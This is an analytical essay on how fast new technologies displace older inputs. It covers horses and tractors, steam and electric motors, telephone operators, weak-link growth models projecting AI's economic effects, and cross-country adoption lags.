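Breeders responded to the tractor much sooner than the animal counts suggest. Colts under a year old fell from about 9% of farm horses and mules just before the First World War to 3.4% in 1925. In 1931 the USDA warned that breeders were raising only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep numbers steady. By then most new farm power came from tractors. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15–30% of the power farmers added each year, except in the worst of the Depression.

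Farmers and breeders switched most of their investment to tractors within about ten years, but the horses already alive took decades to die out. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Few farmers had old animals killed. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. As with catalytic converters, much of the delay came from how long the old stock lasted, and anyone judging by the number of horses in 1930 would have badly underestimated how far the change had gone.

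### Jones's argument from horses to AI

In *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argues that a technology can improve steadily and still replace its rivals suddenly. He writes that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries while people kept using horses for work, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

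Official counts don't support the 90% figure. The number on farms fell from 19.1 million to 7.8 million in those twenty years, a drop of 59%. Including horses in towns would barely change this, because few were left by 1930. A 90% fall from the peak took about forty years, from 1918 to around 1960. Jones hopes people will get "the two decades that horses did", which is about half the time horses had.

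His rate for engines is a reasonable average. DeLong, in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, puts the efficiency of steam engines at 0.5% in about 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% in 1900. If Newcomen's engines were typically 0.5% efficient from 1712, efficiency rose by about 22% a decade between then and 1900. The rise was uneven, with efficiency increasing fivefold between 1800 and 1850 but only doubling in the next fifty years.

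A bigger problem is that steam efficiency does little to explain why tractors replaced draft animals. Farmers needed to know what it cost to plough and weed an acre, and whether the machine could do it in time. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the American South in which tractors cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs by up to half compared with mules. An efficient steam engine couldn't replace a mule in a wet field if it was too heavy to work there. Nobody has a two-century data series for the measures that mattered to farmers, so the record can't show that engines steadily caught up with horses on them.

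Jones's second example is chess. He says that computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and that a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 but lose 90% ten years later. That change equals about 763 Elo points, which would take 15 years at 50 points a year, so either the change took longer than ten years or computers improved by more than 50 points a year.

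Jones's third example is his own work. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude began answering some of them that December, and six months later 80% of the questions Jones used to get no longer reached him. Claude was then answering 30,000 a month. People seem to have asked many more questions once answers were easier to get, much as cheap rail transport led them to send more goods. But Claude took on the extra work itself, whereas the railways had created more work for horses. The replacement was very fast, but it covered only one task at one company, and that company builds the technology.

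### How long replacement takes

A simple calculation shows when steady improvement leads to sudden replacement. Suppose each user switches from horses to engines once engines reach a certain quality, and the most demanding user needs an engine F times as good as the least demanding one does. If quality q grows at a continuous rate g, then

q(t) = q₀ · e^(gt)

The first user switches when q reaches some level a, and the last when it reaches F·a. The time between them is

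T = ln F / g

If F is 2 and engines improve by 20% a decade, g is ln 1.2 / 10, or 0.018 a year, and replacement takes 38 years. At 10% a year, it takes about 7 years.

| Difference between users (F) | 20% a decade | 10% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 years | 4.3 years | 7 months |
| 2 | 38 years | 7.3 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 126 years | 24 years | 3.3 years |

Once engines began to replace horses, the speed of the change depended only on how fast engines improved and how much users differed. It did not depend on how long engines had been improving before the first user switched, so the two centuries in which they had no effect on horses could not be used to predict it. Jones is right that steady progress can bring sudden replacement, but at the rate of improvement he gives for engines, this would happen only if users were very alike.

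The tractor figures allow a rough check. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the quality farmers got per dollar spent on a tractor rose by about half between 1920 and 1955, or 1.2% a year. At that rate, a turnover time of 32 years implies that F was about 1.45 across the middle 80% of farm power. The true difference between farms was probably larger, because rising wages also made tractors more attractive. Even so, it seems that when improvement is this slow, modest differences between users can make replacement take decades.

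In 1930, 26% of farms in the northern plains and neighbouring states had a tractor, compared with 2% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. Users in towns had more uniform needs than farms did, which probably helps explain why cars replaced horses much faster there.

The formula treats each user's requirement as fixed, but requirements changed as tractors replaced horses. Cheap horses and feed slowed the switch by raising the quality a tractor needed to be worth buying, while higher wages sped it up by lowering that quality. The formula also gives only the time until the last user is ready to switch, and old equipment or horses may stay in use for years after that.

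### Whether workers resemble horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1966, when the decline of farm horses was still recent. In 1982, with American unemployment above 10%, he expected machines to replace workers as they had replaced horses. Unemployment has mostly been far lower since then, and typical wages have not fallen as he feared. Most economists now reject the comparison. But in 1900, someone could have pointed to an even longer run of failed predictions that steam engines would replace horses, so the failures so far don't settle whether machines will replace workers.

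Comparative advantage, the principle that two producers can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, didn't save the horse, although it is a common argument for optimism. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why with an example. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse is worse at both, but relatively less bad at ploughing. If it ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to move another 10 ton-miles. The owner gains only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse costs to keep. Once they earn less, the owner has no financial reason to keep the horse, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

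In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) accepts that engines replaced horses but gives several reasons why people are different. The first is that horses and engines were close to perfect substitutes, because engines were better by a similar margin at every task. AI is much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better, or worse, at others, so people can specialise.

The tractor data cast doubt on this reason. Economists measure substitution by how strongly buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes, and the measure is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok cites a figure of just under 2 for workers with and without much education. Manuelli and Seshadri's estimate for horses and tractors is about 5.5, which is higher but still finite. Horses nevertheless lost nearly all their farm work to tractors, so being an imperfect substitute does not guarantee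 anyone a job.

Tabarrok's other reasons are stronger. People can use new tools such as tractors, which horses could not, and they can learn different tasks. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the work of about 1.7 million farm workers and about 23 million animals. Many farm workers moved to jobs in towns, but horses could not, because cars had already replaced them there. People also own machines, and they may well spend some of the income from them on things that other people make or do. They still spend money on horses in this way. The United States had about 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all for recreation.

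DeLong adds that a new machine can make an old input more valuable. More efficient steam engines raised the demand for coal, so mine owners grew rich while engines took work from horses. DeLong borrows this contrast between coal and horses from the journalist Annie Lowrey. He thinks programmers have so far been like coal, because cheaper programming has increased the demand for software. Over a longer period, he expects that any fixed set of tasks could be lost to machines, as the work of horses was.

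All these arguments assume that people can still do some work at a lower cost than machines. If machines could do every task more cheaply, including the new ones, learning another job would not help, and employers would have no reason to give a person tools that a machine could use better. Capital would still provide an income, but only to its owners. Tabarrok concedes part of this. In his worst case, fairly expensive robots with roughly human abilities take many jobs without making the economy much richer.

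The discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history* includes the author's simple model of how fast human work would have to improve to keep wages from falling. Investors choose between equipment for human workers and fully automated production, depending on which earns more. If equipment accounts for a third of the cost of human production, wages hold steady only if human productivity grows at least a third as fast as that of automated production. If automated production improved by 10% a year, human production would have to improve by 3.3% a year, well above the 1–2% that the author takes as normal. The model leaves out any preference for human work, and nobody knows what the rates will be. In this model, though, better tools alone don't protect wages, because people can become more productive every year and still lose investment to machines that are improving faster.

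## Human labour: what mechanisation data show

Unlike horses, people can move to other tasks when a machine takes over their work, so the number of workers is a poor measure of how much of that work machines now do. Economists have instead measured output per worker, compared how long the same task takes by hand and by machine, and studied what happened to people whose jobs disappeared. Steam has the longest record, and it took most of a century to make a noticeable difference to output.

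### Steam and British output per worker

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. The method, called growth accounting, adds two effects:

contribution = (steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power

Between 1870 and 1910, income from stationary engines was 2.2% of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying these figures gives a contribution to growth of about 0.09 percentage points a year. The real cost of a horsepower also halved, which saved the country 1.84% of its income by 1910. Averaged over the forty years, this saving adds another 0.05 points a year. The table gives the results for each period, in percentage points a year.

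| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

At these rates, steam had raised output per worker by about 1% by 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, and by about 23% by 1910. Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, so even in those decades steam supplied only around a quarter of the growth. In 2003 Crafts put the delay after Watt's patent at about 80 years, while the published version, Crafts (2004), puts the peak about 100 years after it. The two figures are compatible because the twenty years in which steam contributed most to growth ran from 81 to 101 years after the patent.

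Steam power spread slowly because it was expensive. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and the cost fell to £8 only by 1870. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines needed better boilers and were not economical in textile mills until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services outside transport used hardly any.

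Growth accounting leaves out benefits that steam brought to people who did not pay for it, such as the gains from firms clustering in cities. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and perhaps substantial afterwards. Including them would raise the estimate of steam's total contribution and shift its timing even later, so the finding that the contribution came late is more secure than the estimate of its size.

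### Electric motors and redesigned factories

The economic historian Paul David found a shorter delay in the United States, where electricity gave its main boost to growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The first opened in 1882, and electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of American horsepower until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in factories in 1899 and about half two decades later. If that share followed a logistic curve, the figures imply a turnover time of about 30 years, close to the 32 years for tractors.

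David attributed the delay to the design of the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short and placed machines where a shaft could reach them. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

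The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter and cheaper building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this layout usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked. Many rebuilt only in the 1920s, when productivity in American manufacturing rose unusually fast. David calculated that the growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of that acceleration. The calculation cannot fully separate the effect of motors from that of other changes in the decade, such as rising wages, which also gave managers a reason to save labour.

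Computers seem to have raised productivity even sooner. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, reports that computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain, and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001. He argues that their contribution was already relatively large before 1995, although the economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

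The larger boost took about 80 years to arrive for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for computing, if the count for computing starts with the first microprocessor in 1971. The apparent steady shortening depends on the starting dates, as do the intervals between prime movers. If the count for steam starts with Newcomen's engine, the delay is almost 140 years. If the count for computing starts with the electronic computers of the mid-1940s, the delay is about 50 years, longer than for electricity.

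### Hand and machine work in the 1890s

In 1894 the US Congress ordered a study of how much labour machines saved, while people who remembered the old methods were still alive. The Commissioner of Labor took five years to complete it. Investigators compared 672 pairs of producers, each pair making the same article, one with hand tools and the other with machines. They recorded every task, how long it took, who did it and whether steam or another source powered it. The commissioner later said the results were too complicated to add up, and hardly anyone analysed them until Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitised the volumes. Their paper, *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, studies the 626 pairs in manufacturing.

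Their example of men's laced shoes shows how much the work itself changed. A shoemaker completed a pair in 72 tasks, while the factory divided the work into 173, of which only 80 used steam power. The shoemaker also traced each customer's feet and carved a wooden form to match, which took 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for a hundred pairs. The factory bought forms in standard sizes from a supplier and used them for thousands of pairs. Part of the labour saving therefore came from giving up made-to-measure shoes, a change that did not require steam power.

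Machines saved a great deal of labour. Bootmakers told an earlier government inquiry that machines cut labour by 80%. In gunmaking, a worker with hand tools finished one musket stock a day, while three workers with specialised machines finished 125 to 150, or at least 40 each. But *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) attributes only about a third of the average difference in working time to powered machinery. Factories also divided the work more finely and produced much larger quantities. As in the electrified factories David described, much of the gain came from reorganising the work around the machines.

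The study's products were not a random sample, its records cover labour time but not prices or total costs, and its investigators scaled small workshops' figures up to quantities those workshops may never have made. It also compares hand and machine production without following the change from one to the other, so it does not show how long the change took. Still, the investigators could find hand producers for most products in the 1890s, about thirty years after steam overtook water power in the United States. Hand production could evidently continue for decades alongside machines that saved most of the labour.

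New tasks, such as tending the steam engine and boxing the shoes, also outnumbered the hand tasks that disappeared. This helps explain how factories could use less labour per shoe and still employ many people, though the number of tasks does not measure the number of jobs.

### Telephone operators

The clearest case of machines eliminating an entire job comes from the telephone network. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T converted more than half of the American network to automatic switching, city by city. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used the differences in timing to compare young women's work in cities that had converted with their work in cities that had not.

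Most of the operators' jobs disappeared soon after a city converted. Young women who reached working age afterwards were still about as likely to have a job, because growth in office work and in services such as restaurants made up for the loss. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely than comparable women to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working.

An operator could lose her job in a single night, but AT&T took 59 years to convert its whole network. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, AT&T converted its first large exchange in 1919, and the last manual exchange in its system closed in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain the delay in a separate study of the company. Operators did much more than connect calls, and AT&T had built its equipment, telephone numbers and billing around them, so it had to change all of these together. Automatic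 switching also became profitable first in large cities, where connecting calls by hand was most complicated, and reached small towns as its cost fell.

Employment in the whole economy has held up much as it did in those cities. A commission that President Johnson set up in 1964 recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through an expected wave of automation. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) note that the wave never came and that a larger share of Americans has a job today. Much of that increase came from women entering paid work, so it does not show that displaced workers found equally good jobs.

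Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) predict that AI will reverse the past pattern and favour occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often male. If so, the experience of factory workers and telephone operators may be a poor guide to who loses their job, even if it remains useful for judging how long the change takes.

### Why cheap machines do not make everything cheap

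American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, while electricity, combustion engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this figure from an article by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist with no connection to the essay *Horses*. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

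Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain this with weak links, meaning tasks that are hard to automate and that limit output however cheap the other tasks become. Their model starts from the idea that production needs many tasks at once. If Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, then

Y^(−m) = a₁·Y₁^(−m) + a₂·Y₂^(−m) + …, where m = (1 − σ)/σ

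The a's are the weights of the tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below 1. As Y₁ grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero but the other terms remain, so output rises only to a ceiling set by the other tasks.

Firms use machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper, and switch to a machine when the two cost the same. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines go on improving faster than people do:

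productivity growth = b + k·d

Here b is the growth in productivity (output from a given amount of labour and equipment) that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources, k is the share of income going to the owners of machines, and d is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, k averaged 0.35, b was estimated at −0.1% a year, and d at 3.6 percentage points a year. Together they give productivity growth of about 1.2% a year, nearly all of it from machines.

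Machines cannot sustain this growth if they only get better at a fixed set of tasks. As those tasks become cheaper, they take up a smaller share of spending, so further improvements add less to growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

Jones and Tonetti found that machine productivity on individual tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity, both across the economy and in all five industries they studied. This result depends heavily on their estimates of how many tasks firms had automated, which they made by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated at different dates. By this method, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about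 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum gap between machine and labour productivity growth in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

The evidence for weak links themselves is better. Most studies find that machines and labour are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Computers' share of national income rose to about 4.3% around 2000 but has since fallen to 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. The model predicts this pattern when something becomes very cheap and people still need everything else.

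### A task that becomes free

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so it offers a simple test of what weak links imply. Suppose a task takes a share s of all spending. In a competitive market its term in the formula is the same share of the total, so if the task becomes free and unlimited, that term disappears and leaves

(new Y)^(−m) = (1 − s)·Y^(−m)

Taking roots gives

new Y / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

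When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and free software raises output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. The gain changes considerably with other values of σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | Tasks worth 2% of output become free | Tasks worth a third of output become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

The last column shows roughly what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free, assuming, as Jones and Tonetti do, that this work accounts for half of all wages. In a later article, Jones assumes that AI replaces half of all inputs and also finds a gain of 19%, which the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

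These figures hold every other task at its old level, so the people who used to do the work that is now free produce nothing. If the labour and equipment used for software moved to other tasks, free software would raise output by about 2.9% with σ at 0.3, which is still small. The difference is much larger for cognitive work, where output would rise by 48% instead of 19% if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well. The full model lets workers move, so this assumption affects the illustration but not the projections.

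### Slow and fast projections

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project growth. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In the slow case, machines keep improving at their average pace in American business since 1950. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve at the pace of the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

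Jones and Tonetti warned in the January 2026 version of their paper that the numbers would change, and they have. Their slides from that month set σ at 0.5, while the March version uses 0.3. The mid-2026 column combines Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), with details of a later version of the paper from the blog Bayesian Investor.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | Mid-2026 |
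|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity (σ) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Minimum lead of machines (points a year) | 5 | 3 | Not given |
| Slow case: extra income per person by 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Slow case: extra income per person by 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Fast case: growth rate in 2040 | Not modelled | Almost 10% | 13% |

Extra income here means income above what steady growth would have produced. In the slow case, annual growth in the March version reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast case it starts at 4.2%, about twice the historical rate, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As in the hyperbolic growth models, the infinity is not meant literally.

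The two cases differ so much because of how strongly growth feeds on itself. The model sums this up in a single number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

g = Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1% a year. In the slow case Φ is 0.95, so growth settles at 19% a year in the distant future. In the fast case it is about 2, and growth never settles. The formula is very sensitive near 1, since a Φ of 0.90 would give 9% and 0.99 would give 99%. The long-run rate in the slow case therefore means very little, but the slow start is more robust. With 3% of tasks impossible to automate, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. With none, it explodes. Yet in the slow case the paths hardly differ for the next 75 years.

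Other economists disagree widely even about the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points. Aghion and Bunel started from Acemoglu's method and changed some of its inputs.

### Whether AI can automate the weak links

Bayesian Investor accepts the logic of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects AI to automate the weak links themselves, with robots of roughly human abilities by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once people are no longer needed for any task that matters for growth, slow human improvement no longer limits output, but other constraints such as energy do. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own fast case when the last human tasks disappear, so the disagreement is mostly about when that happens.

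Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor argues for an earlier date, mainly because of rapid progress in cognitive work, which the author expects to carry over to physical work. General learning methods could make that happen, but there is much less evidence for robots than for software. Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the US government's 2005 robot race, and driving is only one physical task.

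Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model does not allow for AI changing the process of invention. The model lets automation speed up as ideas accumulate, but it uses past data to fix how much each new idea improves machines and how hard each task is to automate. It puts all ideas into one stock, so researchers cannot concentrate on the tasks that hold the economy back, and AI that improves AI has no special role. AI might also help scientists find promising ideas faster, which would change numbers that the model treats as constant.

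This is a strong objection to treating the slow case as a forecast, but a weaker reason to expect very fast growth, because companies have always had an incentive to work on their most expensive bottlenecks, and the historical rate already reflects those efforts. Telephone operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company still took decades to replace them. The fast case also partly accounts for Coey's point by assuming much quicker progress everywhere, although it takes that pace from computer manufacturing between 1987 and 2017, before AI could do much research.

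### More code, but few more releases

Software is the first large field in which AI has taken over much of the work, so weak links should already be visible there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A release also needs someone to decide what to build, test it and fix problems, and users have limited time for new software.

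The weak-link formula can reproduce these numbers. If σ is 0.3 and coding makes up about half the cost of a release, multiplying coding by 2.8 raises releases by 30%. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only about 35%, so software firms would already have most of the gain they could get from faster coding alone. But the same numbers fit a model without weak links, in which σ is 1 and coding makes up about a quarter of the cost. In that case, releases would keep rising as coding grew.

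The study does not show which explanation is right, and it may be too early to tell. Firms may be putting more into each release, or they may still be reorganising their work around AI, as factories did around electric motors. If coding activity doubles again, weak links will be the better explanation if releases barely increase, and the model without weak links will fit better if they rise by another fifth.

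## Cross-country data: whether newer technologies spread faster

Economists have tested the claim that technologies now spread faster, using two centuries of data from most of the world's countries. They estimate how long each invention took to reach each country and how much people used it after it arrived. This tests the claim more thoroughly than comparing a few famous technologies, such as the telephone and the smartphone, as its supporters often do.

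### Estimating when a technology arrived

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates adoption lags, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country. For most technologies, nobody recorded the year of arrival, so Comin and Hobijn estimated it from available figures, such as the tonnage of a country's steamships or the number of its cars.

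In their model, use of a technology grows very quickly just after it arrives, then more slowly until it settles into a steady trend. Leaving out the effects of income, the curve is

ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

Here t is the year, T is the year of arrival, b is the steady trend and c is the strength of the early burst. Countries that use the technology more have a higher a. The growth rate of use is the slope of the curve:

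growth = b + c / (t − T)

Suppose b is 2% a year and c is 1. If use is growing by 12% a year, 10 points of that are above the trend, so the technology arrived 10 years ago (1 ÷ 0.10). If use is growing by 7% a year, 5 points are above the trend, so it arrived 20 years ago (1 ÷ 0.05). Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and used the same values for every country, so only a and T could differ between countries.

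For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The Japanese date is clearly too late for a first arrival, because Mitsubishi began as a steamship company in 1870. The model also fits Japan badly because the country lost almost all its merchant fleet in the Second World War. An estimated lag is better read as a rough guide to when use took off than to when the first machine arrived.

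About two-thirds of the estimates were usable. Most of the others dated the technology's arrival to more than ten years before its invention, often because a country's records began long after the early burst. The assumption that the curve has the same shape everywhere has stronger support. When Comin and Martí Mestieri later let the shape vary between countries, the data were consistent with a common shape in 94% of cases.

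### From steamships to the internet

The published version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2010), covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Newer inventions had shorter lags. In the 2008 version, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or post-war globalisation.

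Two later studies covered more technologies in fewer countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average lag of 42 years across 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), added mobile networks and green technologies and found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies, also in 139 countries.

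| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag, 2017 study (years) | Average lag, 2026 study (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 | 78 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 65 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 26 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 |
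| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | – | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | – | 8 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | – | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

The two studies' estimates in the table never differ by more than nine years, but the studies share a method and much of their data, so each is only weak confirmation of the other. Both show a large decline in lags, which can't continue at the same rate. Personal computers had an average lag of 14 years, and if lags had kept falling by 4.3 years a decade, a technology invented in 2006 would have reached every country immediately.

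Most of the recent decline in lags comes from digital technology. In the 2026 study, six inventions from 1903 to 1924, including aircraft, fertiliser and synthetic fibre, had an average lag of 40 years. The six digital technologies invented since 1973 averaged 8.5 years. The seven other inventions since 1950 averaged 25 years, but three of those are transplants and heart surgery, for which only 16 to 24 countries had usable estimates. Without those three, the average is 33 years, only modestly shorter than for the early twentieth-century inventions.

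### Arrival and intensity of use

A technology can reach a country long before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri also estimated intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the country's income. In their model, intensity corresponds to the height of the curve and the lag to its position in time.

They found that adoption lags had converged across countries. An invention took about 47% as long to reach Western countries (including Japan) as one made a century earlier, and 35% as long to reach the rest of the world. East Asia caught up especially fast. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often got inventions from before 1950 later than sub-Saharan African countries did, but got newer ones about as early as rich countries.

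Intensity of use diverged over the same period. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, but one invented in 1973 only 26% as intensively. This matches the history of energy technologies, which spread faster in latecomer regions but often levelled off lower. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, the income gap between Western and other countries grew 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in reality. When a technology arrives is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to output.

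The averages in both studies understate the gap because they include the rich countries themselves, which are at 100% by definition. Comin and Mestieri put intensity in non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level, and Fink and colleagues put it at 53% in developing economies. Excluding the rich countries lowers these figures to about 36% and 43%.

### Is the gap in use now closing?

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* concludes that the gap between rich and developing economies in how intensively they use new technologies first widened and is now narrowing. In the background paper by Fink and colleagues, among inventions made before 1990, developing economies used the newer ones less intensively relative to rich economies. The pattern reversed for inventions made after 1990. Developing economies reached 110% of rich economies' intensity of use for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135%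 for 4G.

This is weak evidence, because those three generations of mobile network are the only post-1990 technologies in the sample. Fink and colleagues also measured them by how many people lived within range of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone. The 135% figure is relative to the coverage that a country's income would predict. It cannot mean that developing countries cover 35% more of their people than rich countries do, because rich countries have 4G coverage for nearly everyone.

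The gap is still large when measured by users or machines. Average intensity was 43% for mobile phones, 50% for personal computers and 44% for the internet, even with rich countries included. The original database stops in about 2003, so it misses most of the later spread of phones and the internet in poor countries, and the gap may well have narrowed since then. 5G has not followed the pattern of 4G. According to WIPO, 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

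### The countries and technologies that are missing

The data can only include arrivals that have already happened. If they end in 2003, they could include a country that steamships took 180 years to reach, but a technology invented in 1983 could not have a lag of more than 20 years. This can make newer technologies seem to spread faster even if the speed of adoption hasn't changed.

Suppose that every invention, old or new, reaches five countries after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years. The true average lag is always 30 years. An economist who collects the data in 2020 would find this:

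| Year of invention | Lags visible by 2020 (years) | Average lag in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
| 1980 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 |
| 1990 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| 2000 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| 2010 | 10 | 10 |

The average appears to fall by five years a decade, slightly faster than the 4.3 years that Comin and Hobijn found, but only because the slow countries are missing from the later rows.

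The real data have this problem too. Comin and Hobijn used only countries with more than ten years of figures for a technology, and their data ended in 2003. This excluded any country whose figures began after 1993, so no lag could exceed about 10 years for the internet or 20 for personal computers. In the 2026 study, which builds on the same database, 99% of internet lags are at most 10 years and 99% of personal computer lags are at most 19, which is what such a cut-off would produce. Only 45 of the 139 countries had enough internet data for an estimate. If the other 94 went online in 1997 on average, the average lag across all 139 was about 11 years, compared with 6 for the 45 countries alone.

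Even 11 years is much less than the telephone's 51. Missing latecomers can't explain the decline among older inventions, because nearly every country has had cars and telephones for decades and few are left to adopt them. Gaps in the older records may also make the acceleration look smaller than it was. Comin and Hobijn note that poor countries often lack usable data on the oldest technologies, which were also the slowest to spread. Including those countries would probably raise the early technologies' averages.

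The choice of technologies is harder to correct for. Comin and Mestieri picked major technologies with data from both rich and poor countries, and assumed that these represented all inventions of the past two centuries. Their sample leaves out failures, which shortens the average lag in every period. The distortion is probably greater for recent inventions, because slow ones haven't yet had time to become major. The list includes the steamship, which took more than a century to reach many countries, but leaves out any invention from 1988 that will take as long. It also omits nuclear power, which first supplied a grid more than seventy years ago but is still used in only about thirty countries.

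### When an invention begins

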